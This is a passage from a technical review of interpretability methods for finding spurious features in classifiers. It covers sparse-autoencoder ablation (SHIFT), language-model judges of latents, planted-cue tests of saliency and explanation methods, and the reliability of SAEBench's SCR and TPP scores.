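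The embedding SAE processes each token without context, yet ablating its latents achieved almost all of the improvement. Much of the bias therefore enters through individual words, and deleting those words from the text might work equally well. The best result came from a single TopK SAE, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latent activations. This task does not seem to require SAEs throughout the model.

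The results extend to at least one other pair of professions. With a Pythia-70M probe trained on architects and journalists, Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy from 63% to 88%. This was the best result of the SAEs they tried, so a researcher without a balanced dataset for choosing an SAE might get a smaller improvement.

### A language model as the judge

Comparing many SAEs by hand would require reading thousands of latents, so Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to judge them. For each latent, the prompt contains the five passages that activate it most, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five tokens it promotes most. The prompt also includes four worked examples of scoring. The model first summarises the evidence in a few sentences, then rates how closely the latent relates to each concept on a list that includes "gender"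 and "nurse". A score of 4 means that most of the evidence clearly relates to the concept, and 0 means that none of it does, even distantly.

To check the judge, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at disagreements and revised the prompt. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. As an invented example, if they agreed on 80% of latents and chance agreement were 64%, κ would be 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. Karvonen and colleagues report a κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and they regard anything above 0.4 as reasonable.

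These values are only moderate, and 60 examples are too few to estimate them precisely. With the invented percentages above, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.72. The researchers probably measured agreement on the same examples they used to revise the prompt, so it may be lower for new latents.

The judge also tended to give a score of 0 to latents that were related to a concept. When SHIFT ablates latents that seem unrelated to profession, wrongly scoring a profession-related latent 0 removes part of the intended feature. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted any score of 1 or more as related. But a score of 1 means that no passage directly concerns the concept and only single words are distantly connected to it, so this rule can also keep latents that have little to do with the task.

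Using the judge made limited difference to how the SAEs compared. Karvonen and colleagues scored each SAE on how much bias its ablations removed, with and without the judge's filter, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81. The unfiltered score takes only seconds to compute and may be good enough for ranking SAEs. The correlation doesn't validate the judge's individual decisions, because it would also be high if the filter rejected very few latents, or rejected a similar share of useful ones from every SAE.

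### Dictionaries specialised to a domain

A judge can't reject a spurious feature if the SAE has no latent for it, and SAEs trained on general text may lack latents for features that are rare in that text but matter for the task. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) address this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by fine-tuning existing SAEs on text from the relevant domain. For the biography task, they used five biographies to find 8 million tokens of similar text in the Pile, a large text collection, and fine-tuned all their Pythia-70M SAEs on it. Afterwards, 908 latents responded to the task's texts instead of 602.

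| SAEs | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General, retrained classifier | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised, retrained classifier | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |

Muhamed and colleagues emphasise the 12.5-point increase on the worst group, but the comparison doesn't seem fair. They ranked latents by their effect on gender accuracy on the balanced set, without human judgement, then tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement and exactly 55 ablations. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra labels and tuning.

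The 88.5% is also slightly too high to be consistent with the rest of its row. With equally sized groups, the other two figures imply that female professors and male nurses averaged 86.8%, and the worst group can't be above that average. After retraining, the specialised SAEs were ahead by only half a point.

A second experiment gives better evidence that missing latents matter. Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each general SAE, to simulate a dictionary with gaps. Worst-group accuracy was then only 48.6% after ablation, and retraining the classifier raised it to 57.1%. When they fine-tuned the reduced SAEs on the retrieved text before ablation, accuracy reached 78.8%, and 88.5% with retraining.

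Retraining, the fourth step of SHIFT, failed with the reduced general SAEs. It left profession accuracy at about 80% and gender accuracy at about 68%, almost the same as before. Too much gender information remained in the activations, and the ambiguous labels gave the classifier no reason to stop using it.

### Editing an image classifier by hand

The biography experiments create the correlation artificially by choosing which people to include. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead examines correlations already present in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, so a model can learn to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car.

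A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of such a model. For a given image and class, they used gradients to estimate effects, then built a circuit from the three most important latents in each layer. They averaged each latent's activation over all patches, which makes the circuit much smaller but loses information about where in the image something appears.

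They studied seven classes that earlier work had linked to spurious features. For each class, they took a single image containing the spurious feature, interpreted its circuit and identified the latent responsible. In the freight car circuit, a late latent for freight cars received its input from latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. They ablated the graffiti latent and kept the others.

The test measured how well the model's class score separates images of the real object from images that contain only the spurious feature. Ablating one latent per class raised the mean AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of each class, reached a mean AUC of 0.917 with the same accuracy, so the ablation achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's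 improvement in AUC.

This is encouraging because one image was enough to find a latent that mattered for the whole class. But the researchers chose classes with documented problems and images that showed those problems, so the experiment tests whether a person can locate a known spurious feature more than whether they can discover a new one.

Image features can also be hard for a judge to interpret. Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 latents in three vision transformers and found those in the middle layers hardest to interpret. Some responded to the space between two objects, for example, or to a vanishing point. Interpretation was considerably easier when annotators saw the patch that activated a latent most as well as the whole image. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that manual annotation is subjective and that annotators may miss subtle features.

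### Where the judgement can fail

Latents that mix both features, such as those that feature hedging produces, can be hard to recognise. Suppose a latent activates at 3 on average for female nurses, 1.5 for male nurses, 1.5 for female professors and 0 for male professors. It responds equally to profession and gender. The texts that activate it most would nearly all be about female nurses, so one judge might call it a nursing latent and another a latent for women. If a judge ablates it, retraining can make up for the lost part of the intended feature, provided other latents also carry information about profession. Texts sampled from the whole range of activations would make the mixture easier to notice than the strongest examples alone.

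A label based on top-activating texts can also mislead, because it describes what makes a latent fire, which may differ from how the latent affects the output. The list of promoted tokens is meant to show that effect, but it shows the effect on the language model's next word, not on the classifier's output. A latent that fires on "nurse" could push the classifier toward its "nurse" label partly because the latent's direction overlaps with the direction for women. The latent's effect on the loss wouldn't reveal this, because every nurse in the ambiguous set is a woman.

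The source of the texts adds to this uncertainty. Marks and colleagues interpreted latents without looking at any additional biographies, which supports their claim that SHIFT needs no further data from the task. But a latent may respond to something in biographies that rarely appears among its strongest examples in general text.

Annotators also make systematic mistakes. When Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe latents, many labelled them by topic and overlooked grammar. They might write "text about politics" for a latent that fires on plural nouns. Someone could likewise keep a latent that fires on female pronouns in medical texts because they mistook it for a medical one. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary between annotators and with the task.

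Judges' expectations can also influence the decision. The people who judged the biography latents knew that gender was the spurious feature, and they rejected 82% of the circuit in Pythia-70M and 93% in Gemma-2-2B. This knowledge probably made little difference for latents for pronouns and names, but it matters more for ambiguous ones. For example, a judge looking for gender may reject a latent for words about caring for others, while a judge thinking about nursing may keep it. The language model judge has a similar advantage, because its prompt names gender as one of the concepts to consider. A stricter test would give judges only a description of the task. It would also include some classifiers with no planted spurious feature, to measure how often judges reject latents that the classifier should be using.

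## Scoring detection when the spurious cue is known

To judge whether a method's findings are correct, researchers need a classifier with a known flaw. For the biographies, they created the flaw by choosing which people to include. They can also add a *cue*, such as a rare word or a stamp in the corner of an image, to the training examples of one class. If the classifier relies on the cue after training, a good method should detect it.

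### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe such a test for text classifiers. In the simplest version, they copied some of the texts in a dataset, inserted one of two made-up tokens at a random place in each copy, and labeled each copy by its token alone. They added the copies to the dataset, making it 20% larger, then trained one model on the enlarged dataset and a control model on the original texts.

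They then tested both kinds of model on new texts that all contained a cue. The models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate, while the control models were 50% accurate, which is chance. The high accuracy shows that the models trained on the mixture learned the cue, and the control models' accuracy shows that nothing else in the texts could have produced that result. On ordinary texts, planting the cue lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a normal test set would not have revealed the problem.

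Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check image classifiers with a direct intervention. They take images that the model does not assign to the cue's class $j$, add the cue, and count how often the prediction switches to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

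If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of their cues, and normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class.

A model may ignore a planted cue or use it only slightly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the actor linked to the opposite label reduced accuracy from 77% to 44%. With the names in 1% of reviews, the model misclassified every review altered this way. But when each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points. Whether a cue is used also depends on the model. For ten cues in one dataset, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) confirmed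 that BERT used nine and RoBERTa six.

If a model ignores a planted cue, a method that describes the model correctly will not report the cue. Counting this as a miss would reward methods that only find correlations in the dataset. Reporting the ignored cue is a false alarm.

The control model is needed because a method may report a cue just for standing out. For example, a method that responds to edges will highlight a sharp-edged stamp on an X-ray whether or not the model relies on it. The test therefore also runs the method on the control model, using inputs that contain the cue. The control may still rely on other spurious features, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that they can rule out reliance only on the three cues they tested.

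### Precision, recall, rank and false alarms

Suppose a method ranks words by their importance to a classifier and reports the top $k$. Let $h$ be the number of reported words that are planted cues the model really uses, and $n$ the total number of such cues. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{h}{n}$$

The *false alarm rate* is the share of planted cues that the method reports for the control model, which uses none of them.

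In a hypothetical example, researchers plant eight words and the method reports ten, including six of the eight. Its precision is 6/10, or 60%, and its recall is 6/8, or 75%. On the control model, which ignores the planted words, it still flags four of the eight, so the false alarm rate is 50%. Despite the high recall, finding a word on the list therefore multiplies the odds that the model uses it by only 0.75/0.50, or 1.5.

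If an intervention then shows that the model ignores one of the two missed words, recall rises to 6/7, or 86%. The four other reported words aren't necessarily mistakes either. Some may belong to the intended feature, such as "boring" in a negative review, and others may be spurious features that were already in the data. They count against precision because only the planted words are known to be spurious.

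The *rank* of a cue is its position in the full list. It distinguishes a cue in 11th place from one in 500th, while a top-ten list misses both. For a cue made of several tokens, Bastings and colleagues use the position of the last one to appear. They also set $k$ to the number of tokens in the cue, which makes precision and recall equal. If a two-token cue has its tokens in 1st and 25th place, its precision is 50% and its rank is 25.

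Chance performance depends on the length of the text. A single random guess finds a one-token cue 5% of the time in a 20-token text and 0.5% of the time in a 200-token text.

### Planted words and input saliency

Bastings and colleagues used these measures to compare *input saliency* methods, which score each token of a text by its influence on the prediction. The simplest scores a token by the length of the gradient of the model's output with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Another uses the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Integrated gradients work as they do for latents, starting here from a neutral input. LIME repeatedly hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output based on which tokens remain.

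There are three types of planted cue. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens are present and their order determines the label. For both two-token types, single special tokens were also added to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be enough to predict the label.

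The table shows precision on three datasets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
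| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

No method is best for both models. Gradient length finds nearly every cue in BERT, but in the LSTM it finds only about half the tokens of a two-token cue. Gradient times input is perfect on single-token cues in the LSTM but poor in BERT. A test with only single-token cues would have missed much of these differences.

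Small choices within a method matter as much. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduces precision in BERT to 0.34–0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. For integrated gradients in BERT, the result depends heavily on the neutral input. The table uses a mask token as this input for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. Replacing the mask token with a zero vector lowers BERT's precision on single tokens from 0.69–0.99 to 0.29–0.59.

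Rank can distinguish methods that have similar precision. For ordered pairs in the toxicity data, gradient length and the gradient average have precisions of 0.56 and 0.60 in the LSTM. But to find both parts of the cue, a reader would have to go 13 tokens down the list on average with gradient length, and 21 with the gradient average.

These figures come from one training run per model. The cues are also stronger than most natural ones, because the tokens appear nowhere else in the language and predict the label perfectly. A list of tokens can show only cues that consist of tokens. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, instead plants cues by having language models rewrite texts with a particular word choice or sentiment. It then checks that the rewriting worked, using word frequencies and a sentiment classifier. These cues have no fixed position in the text, so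 there is no correct token for a saliency method to find.

### Three kinds of explanation for image classifiers

The work by Adebayo and colleagues is the usual reference for tests of this kind. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and recognise ten breeds of dog. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They tested three kinds of explanation:

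- *Input attribution* is the image version of input saliency. It produces a heatmap of the pixels that influence the prediction.
- *Concept activation* measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images with and without the concept, say a hospital tag, and trains a linear probe on the network's activations to separate them. The probe's weights form the *concept activation vector* $\theta_c$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is $\nabla_h f_k \cdot \theta_c$, the change in the class score as the activation $h$ moves in that direction.
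- *Training-point ranking* sorts the training images by their influence on one test prediction. It estimates how much the loss on the test image would change if a training image had more weight.

Three measures compare the explanations from a spurious model with a known answer or with those from a normal model. Let $E_{\text{spu}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ be the explanations from the two models, $S$ the similarity between two explanations, and $g$ the ideal explanation, which highlights only the cue:

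$$\text{K-SSD} = S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{cue}}),\, g\big)$$
$$\text{CCM} = S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x),\, E_{\text{norm}}(x)\big)$$
$$\text{FAM} = S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{cue}}),\, E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$$

A good explanation method should score high on the Known Spurious Signal Detection measure (K-SSD). The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) uses only images without the cue, to represent the position of someone who doesn't know the cue and has no images that show it. A high CCM means that the spurious model's explanations look normal, so they wouldn't alert this person to the problem. The False Alarm Measure (FAM) is high when explanations look the same whether or not the model uses the cue.

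For heatmaps, $S$ is a standard index of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results on bone age for the plain gradient and for *guided backpropagation*, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

| Measure | Ideal | Tag: gradient | Tag: guided | Blur: gradient | Blur: guided |
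|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | high | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CCM | low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| FAM | low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the cue is known and visible, the heatmaps highlight it. Guided backpropagation finds the tag best but does worst on the other two measures. Neither method finds the blur, but this result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix table with differently named measures gives similarities to the ground truth of 0.49 to 0.92 for a bone-age model that relies on blur.

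The results for the control models are more worrying. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal model's heatmaps with the ideal explanation for the spurious model. On dog breeds, the normal model's plain-gradient heatmaps had a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the spurious model's. The heatmaps therefore highlighted the tag slightly more clearly for the model that ignored it. Without the normal model for comparison, 0.71 would have looked like a success.

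Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, its scores distinguished spurious models from normal ones. It failed to detect the blur, even when they supplied the blur as a concept.

When a model relies on a cue, training-point ranking returns more training images with that cue for a test image that contains it. This held for all three cues. However, a common quality check for these rankings measures whether the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. Spurious models did better on this check than normal ones because all the training images with the cue come from one class. The check could therefore increase confidence in a flawed model.

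### When the user doesn't know the cue

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three kinds of explanation reliably reveals an unknown cue. Concept activation requires the user to think of the concept first. When the concepts were only anatomical, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. Training-point ranking needs a test image that contains the cue, and someone who doesn't know about the cue has no reason to choose one.

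The evidence for heatmaps is less clear. On images without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods had a CCM between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly what Adebayo and colleagues call weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But heatmaps from two normal models trained from different random weights might differ just as much, and even if the difference were real, a person couldn't tell from it what was wrong.

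They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend deploying it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group in advance about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

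| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that received the warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the spurious model. Heatmaps and concept scores still lowered the median rating of the spurious model by a point compared with the normal one, even among people who had not received the warning. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how large the effect was.

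The judges in SHIFT, like the group that received the warning, knew about the spurious cue. Latents may be easier to interpret than heatmaps, but judges without that knowledge might still do worse.

### Information that people may not see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that K-SSD, CCM and FAM are hard to interpret because each kind of explanation needs its own similarity function, so scores aren't comparable across kinds, and because the scores have no built-in chance level. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced heatmaps with noise, K-SSD was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for an ideal heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so this result probably depends on how one scales the heatmaps and computes the index.

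Cardozo and colleagues test explanations with a classifier instead of a person. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't, all with different starting weights. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a model that relies on the cue. The *Explainer Divergence Score* is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. A score of 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing, whatever the kind of explanation.

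The tests used two sets of artificial images of simple shapes. The spurious cue was a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. The scores below are percentages for these cues, in that order.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80, 83, 72 | 100, 100, 99 |
| Influential training images | 89, 88, 80 | 68, 87, 70 |
| Extracted concepts | 72, 71, 74 | 60, 72, 57 |

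Every score is above chance, so all these explanations contain some information about whether the model is spurious. On 3dshapes, the heatmaps revealed whether the model was spurious 98 to 100% of the time even for images from other classes that lacked the cue. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use, though they did not test this with people.

This result doesn't quite contradict Adebayo and colleagues. An ideal heatmap, which highlights the cue where the model uses it and the shape everywhere else, scores only 49% on the same type of image, because on those images it looks the same for both kinds of model. The classifier must therefore be using something else, perhaps a general effect of training on altered images. It can detect that a model is spurious but can't identify which feature is responsible. It was also trained on 140 models labelled for the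 same cue it was tested on, and someone looking for an unknown cue has no such models.

### Few tests of SAE latents and circuits

Few studies seem to have applied this kind of scoring to SAE latents or circuits in language models. The closest is the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues with actors' names. After confirming that GPT-2 used the names, they used *path patching* to look for the components responsible. Path patching is a form of activation patching that controls which later components receive the changed activation. They replaced the name of the actor linked to negative reviews with a random name of the same length and gender, and measured how each component's change affected the choice between "positive" and "negative".

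Three attention heads in the last layers had most of the direct effect, and one had a much larger effect than the other two. These heads attend to the planted name and push the prediction toward the name's label. They get their information mainly from MLPs, especially the first, which seems to retrieve what the model has learned about the name.

To check this circuit, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on positive reviews with a random name, but inserted the activations that the planted name produces along the circuit. The planted name itself lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the circuit alone lowered it by 11.0. For negative reviews, where the name helps, the circuit reproduced 11.4 points of the 16.6-point gain. The circuit therefore accounts for more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

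The two inputs differ only in the name, so this is a search for the mechanism behind a known cue. Eshuijs and colleagues also used their findings to build a detection method, Head-based Token Attribution, which traces these late heads' contributions back to individual tokens. They report that it detects shortcuts effectively. It looks for a cue in one or a few words, and it analyzes attention heads rather than latents.

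*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) does use an SAE and a control condition, but to detect whether someone has mixed harmful examples into a language model's fine-tuning data. It compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Parekh reports perfect separation when 1% of the examples are harmful, and no false alarms after harmless fine-tuning. Like the Explainer Divergence Score, the method detects that something is wrong with a model, which is easier than naming the spurious feature.

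A control model also helps show whether an intervention removes a flaw or just damages the model. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) compares language models that have already seen a benchmark's questions (contaminated models) with models that have not. Patching 5,000 neurons, 1.4% of those in Llama2-7B, lowered the contaminated model's accuracy to about that of the uncontaminated model, which barely changed. When 20,000 neurons were patched, both models got worse. Without the uncontaminated model for comparison, the contaminated model's further decline could have been mistaken for the removal of more contamination effects.

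Other studies look for spurious features without planting a cue. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a language model read descriptions of the latents behind several probes, and the researchers removed the latents it ranked as most spurious. They concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason these probes did poorly on new kinds of data. This may be true, but without a known answer it is hard to tell whether the probes had few spurious latents or the language model missed them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) instead counts the failures that a method exposes. Using saliency scores to choose which words of a text to change exposed 2.3 times as many verified failures as using simpler rules. Such counts can be used to rank methods but not to calculate recall, because the total number of failures is unknown.

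Latents are also harder to score than words, because a latent has to be matched to the cue first, while a planted word only has to be looked up on the list. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes latents that seem to detect reasoning but may only respond to words such as "wait", common in reasoning texts. A judge who labelled such a latent "reasoning" would miss the cue even though the method had reported the right latent. With a planted cue, researchers could check the match by adding the cue to a text and seeing whether the latent fires. If a cue is split over several latents, finding any one of them could count as a detection, as long as the test counts the cue only once.

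The biography experiment already has most of what such a test needs. Marks and colleagues scored SHIFT by the classifier's accuracy after ablation, which doesn't show how many of the top-ranked latents tracked gender. Their oracle could serve as the control, because its predictions show no overall dependence on gender. Running the same search on both classifiers would show how often gender latents rank high for a classifier that doesn't rely on gender.

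## Scoring by how much bias is removed

Nobody knows in advance which of an SAE's latents track gender, so researchers usually score a search by the effect of ablating the latents it finds, instead of checking each one. If these are the latents that carry the bias, ablating them should restore the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set. Karvonen and colleagues based a score on this idea called *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR), which is one of *SAEBench*'s eight measures of SAE quality. A later audit by a *SAEBench* co-author recommends against using SCR.

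### The SCR score

SCR is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation recovers:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's profession accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 0 means ablation did not change accuracy, and a negative score means accuracy fell.

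In Marks and colleagues' Pythia-70M experiment, SHIFT scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The table shows scores calculated the same way from their other published accuracies and from worst-group accuracy, which SCR doesn't normally use.

| Method | Pythia: SCR | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: SCR | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
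| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

Before rounding, SHIFT with retraining scored 1.003 in Pythia-70M, because it was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the oracle. A debiased classifier can score slightly above 1 by chance, since the oracle is also a classifier trained on a limited number of texts. The average can also hide a worse result on one group. The neuron skyline recovered 44% of the lost accuracy overall but only 25% on the worst group.

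SHIFT's low score in Gemma-2-2B shows a different problem. After ablation, the classifier barely depended on gender but seemed to predict one profession too often. SCR measures only profession accuracy, so a low score can mean either that the bias remains or that removing it damaged the classifier.

The score also becomes less precise when the biased classifier is fairly accurate. With the 31-point gap in Pythia-70M, a one-point error in $A_{\text{abl}}$ changes the score by 0.03. If the biased classifier started at 86% and the oracle reached 95%, the same error would change it by 0.11.

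### The datasets and the number of latents

For the biographies, Karvonen and colleagues paired professors with nurses and architects with journalists. They also used Amazon reviews, where the two features are product category and sentiment. A biased training set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. Other category pairs include software with electronics and pet supplies with office products.

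They chose pairs on which the biased probe was at least 60% accurate on both features, because removing the spurious feature can't help a probe that never learned the intended one. Which feature counts as spurious is partly a matter of convenience. For example, in Gemma-2-2B they ablated profession latents instead. The best result for professors and nurses raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%, which counts as a success under this score.

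*SAEBench* sets the top $N$ latents for the spurious feature to zero. It uses this method rather than steering, which pushes a few latents to chosen values, because steering can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many other latents. Zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the chosen latents include all those that carry it. *SAEBench* tests values of $N$ from 5 to 500 and bases its main results on 20, few enough for a person to reasonably inspect.

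The choice of $N$ can change which SAE looks better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports mean SCR over five runs for two public SAEs from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000.

| Latents ablated | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
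| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

The smaller SAE is well ahead when $N$ is 10, but not when $N$ is 100 or more. Its score peaks at $N = 50$ and then falls, probably because further ablations remove more of the intended feature than of the spurious one.

*SAEBench* found that most SAE designs scored lower on SCR as their dictionaries grew. A fixed $N$ is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline remained when the researchers varied $N$, so they suspect that wider SAEs split features across more latents. The exception was the *Matryoshka SAE*, which is trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, then from a larger part, then from the whole. This seems to preserve latents for general features. In Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR scores at the usual levels of sparsity, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction.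 They had no SCR advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M.

The number of latents, $N$, also matters when researchers use SCR to judge a change in training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained finished SAEs for another 15 million tokens with an added penalty for changing the language model's predictions. With $N$ = 20, SCR rose for TopK SAEs and fell for the older ReLU design. The gains for TopK were clearly larger with the best $N$ chosen for each SAE, which requires a balanced test set.

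### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that researchers can correlate artificially, while *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) needs only one set of classes, such as several professions. The researchers train a probe for each class, ablate the top $N$ latents for one class, and measure how much each probe's accuracy drops. If the SAE represents the classes with separate latents, ablating the nurse latents should lower the nurse probe's accuracy without affecting the other probes.

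Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablation of the latents for class $i$. The score is

$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The formula above has the opposite sign from the one in *SAEBench*, which subtracts $A_j$ from $A_{i,j}$. The published version would give a good SAE a negative score, although the benchmark treats high scores as good. Chanin describes the measure as the targeted probe's loss minus the other probes' average loss, which matches the formula above.

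In a hypothetical example with three professions, ablating each profession's latents lowers its own probe's accuracy by 30, 20 and 10 points respectively, and every other probe's accuracy by 2 points. The mean loss is 20 points for the targeted probes and 2 for the others, so TPP is 0.18. The original formula from Karvonen and colleagues uses the maximum signed change in accuracy instead of the mean loss. It would give −10 − (−2) = −8 points, or −0.08. The largest signed change is the smallest loss, so the two professions with larger losses would not affect the first term.

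TPP tests whether an SAE separates related features, not whether a method finds a bias, because it doesn't involve a spurious feature. When no language model filtered the latents, an SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to its having about 9,000 latents active at once. *SAEBench* later compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of that model with random weights. The SAEs for the real model generally scored much higher on the other measures, but not on TPP. The researchers caution that this comparison is unreliable because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

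### Repeating the test on the same SAE

Chanin tested six of the benchmark's measures in three ways. The simplest was to run each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any variation in the score is noise from the measure itself. The table shows results for the SAE with about 65,000 latents. *Sparse probing*, included for comparison, trains a classifier on only the few latents most related to a label. This version uses five latents and covers 113 datasets.

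| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative to mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, $N$ = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N$ = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N$ = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N$ = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| Sparse probing | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the score from one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.78, and the threshold is 2.78 × √2 × $s$, or about 3.93$s$.

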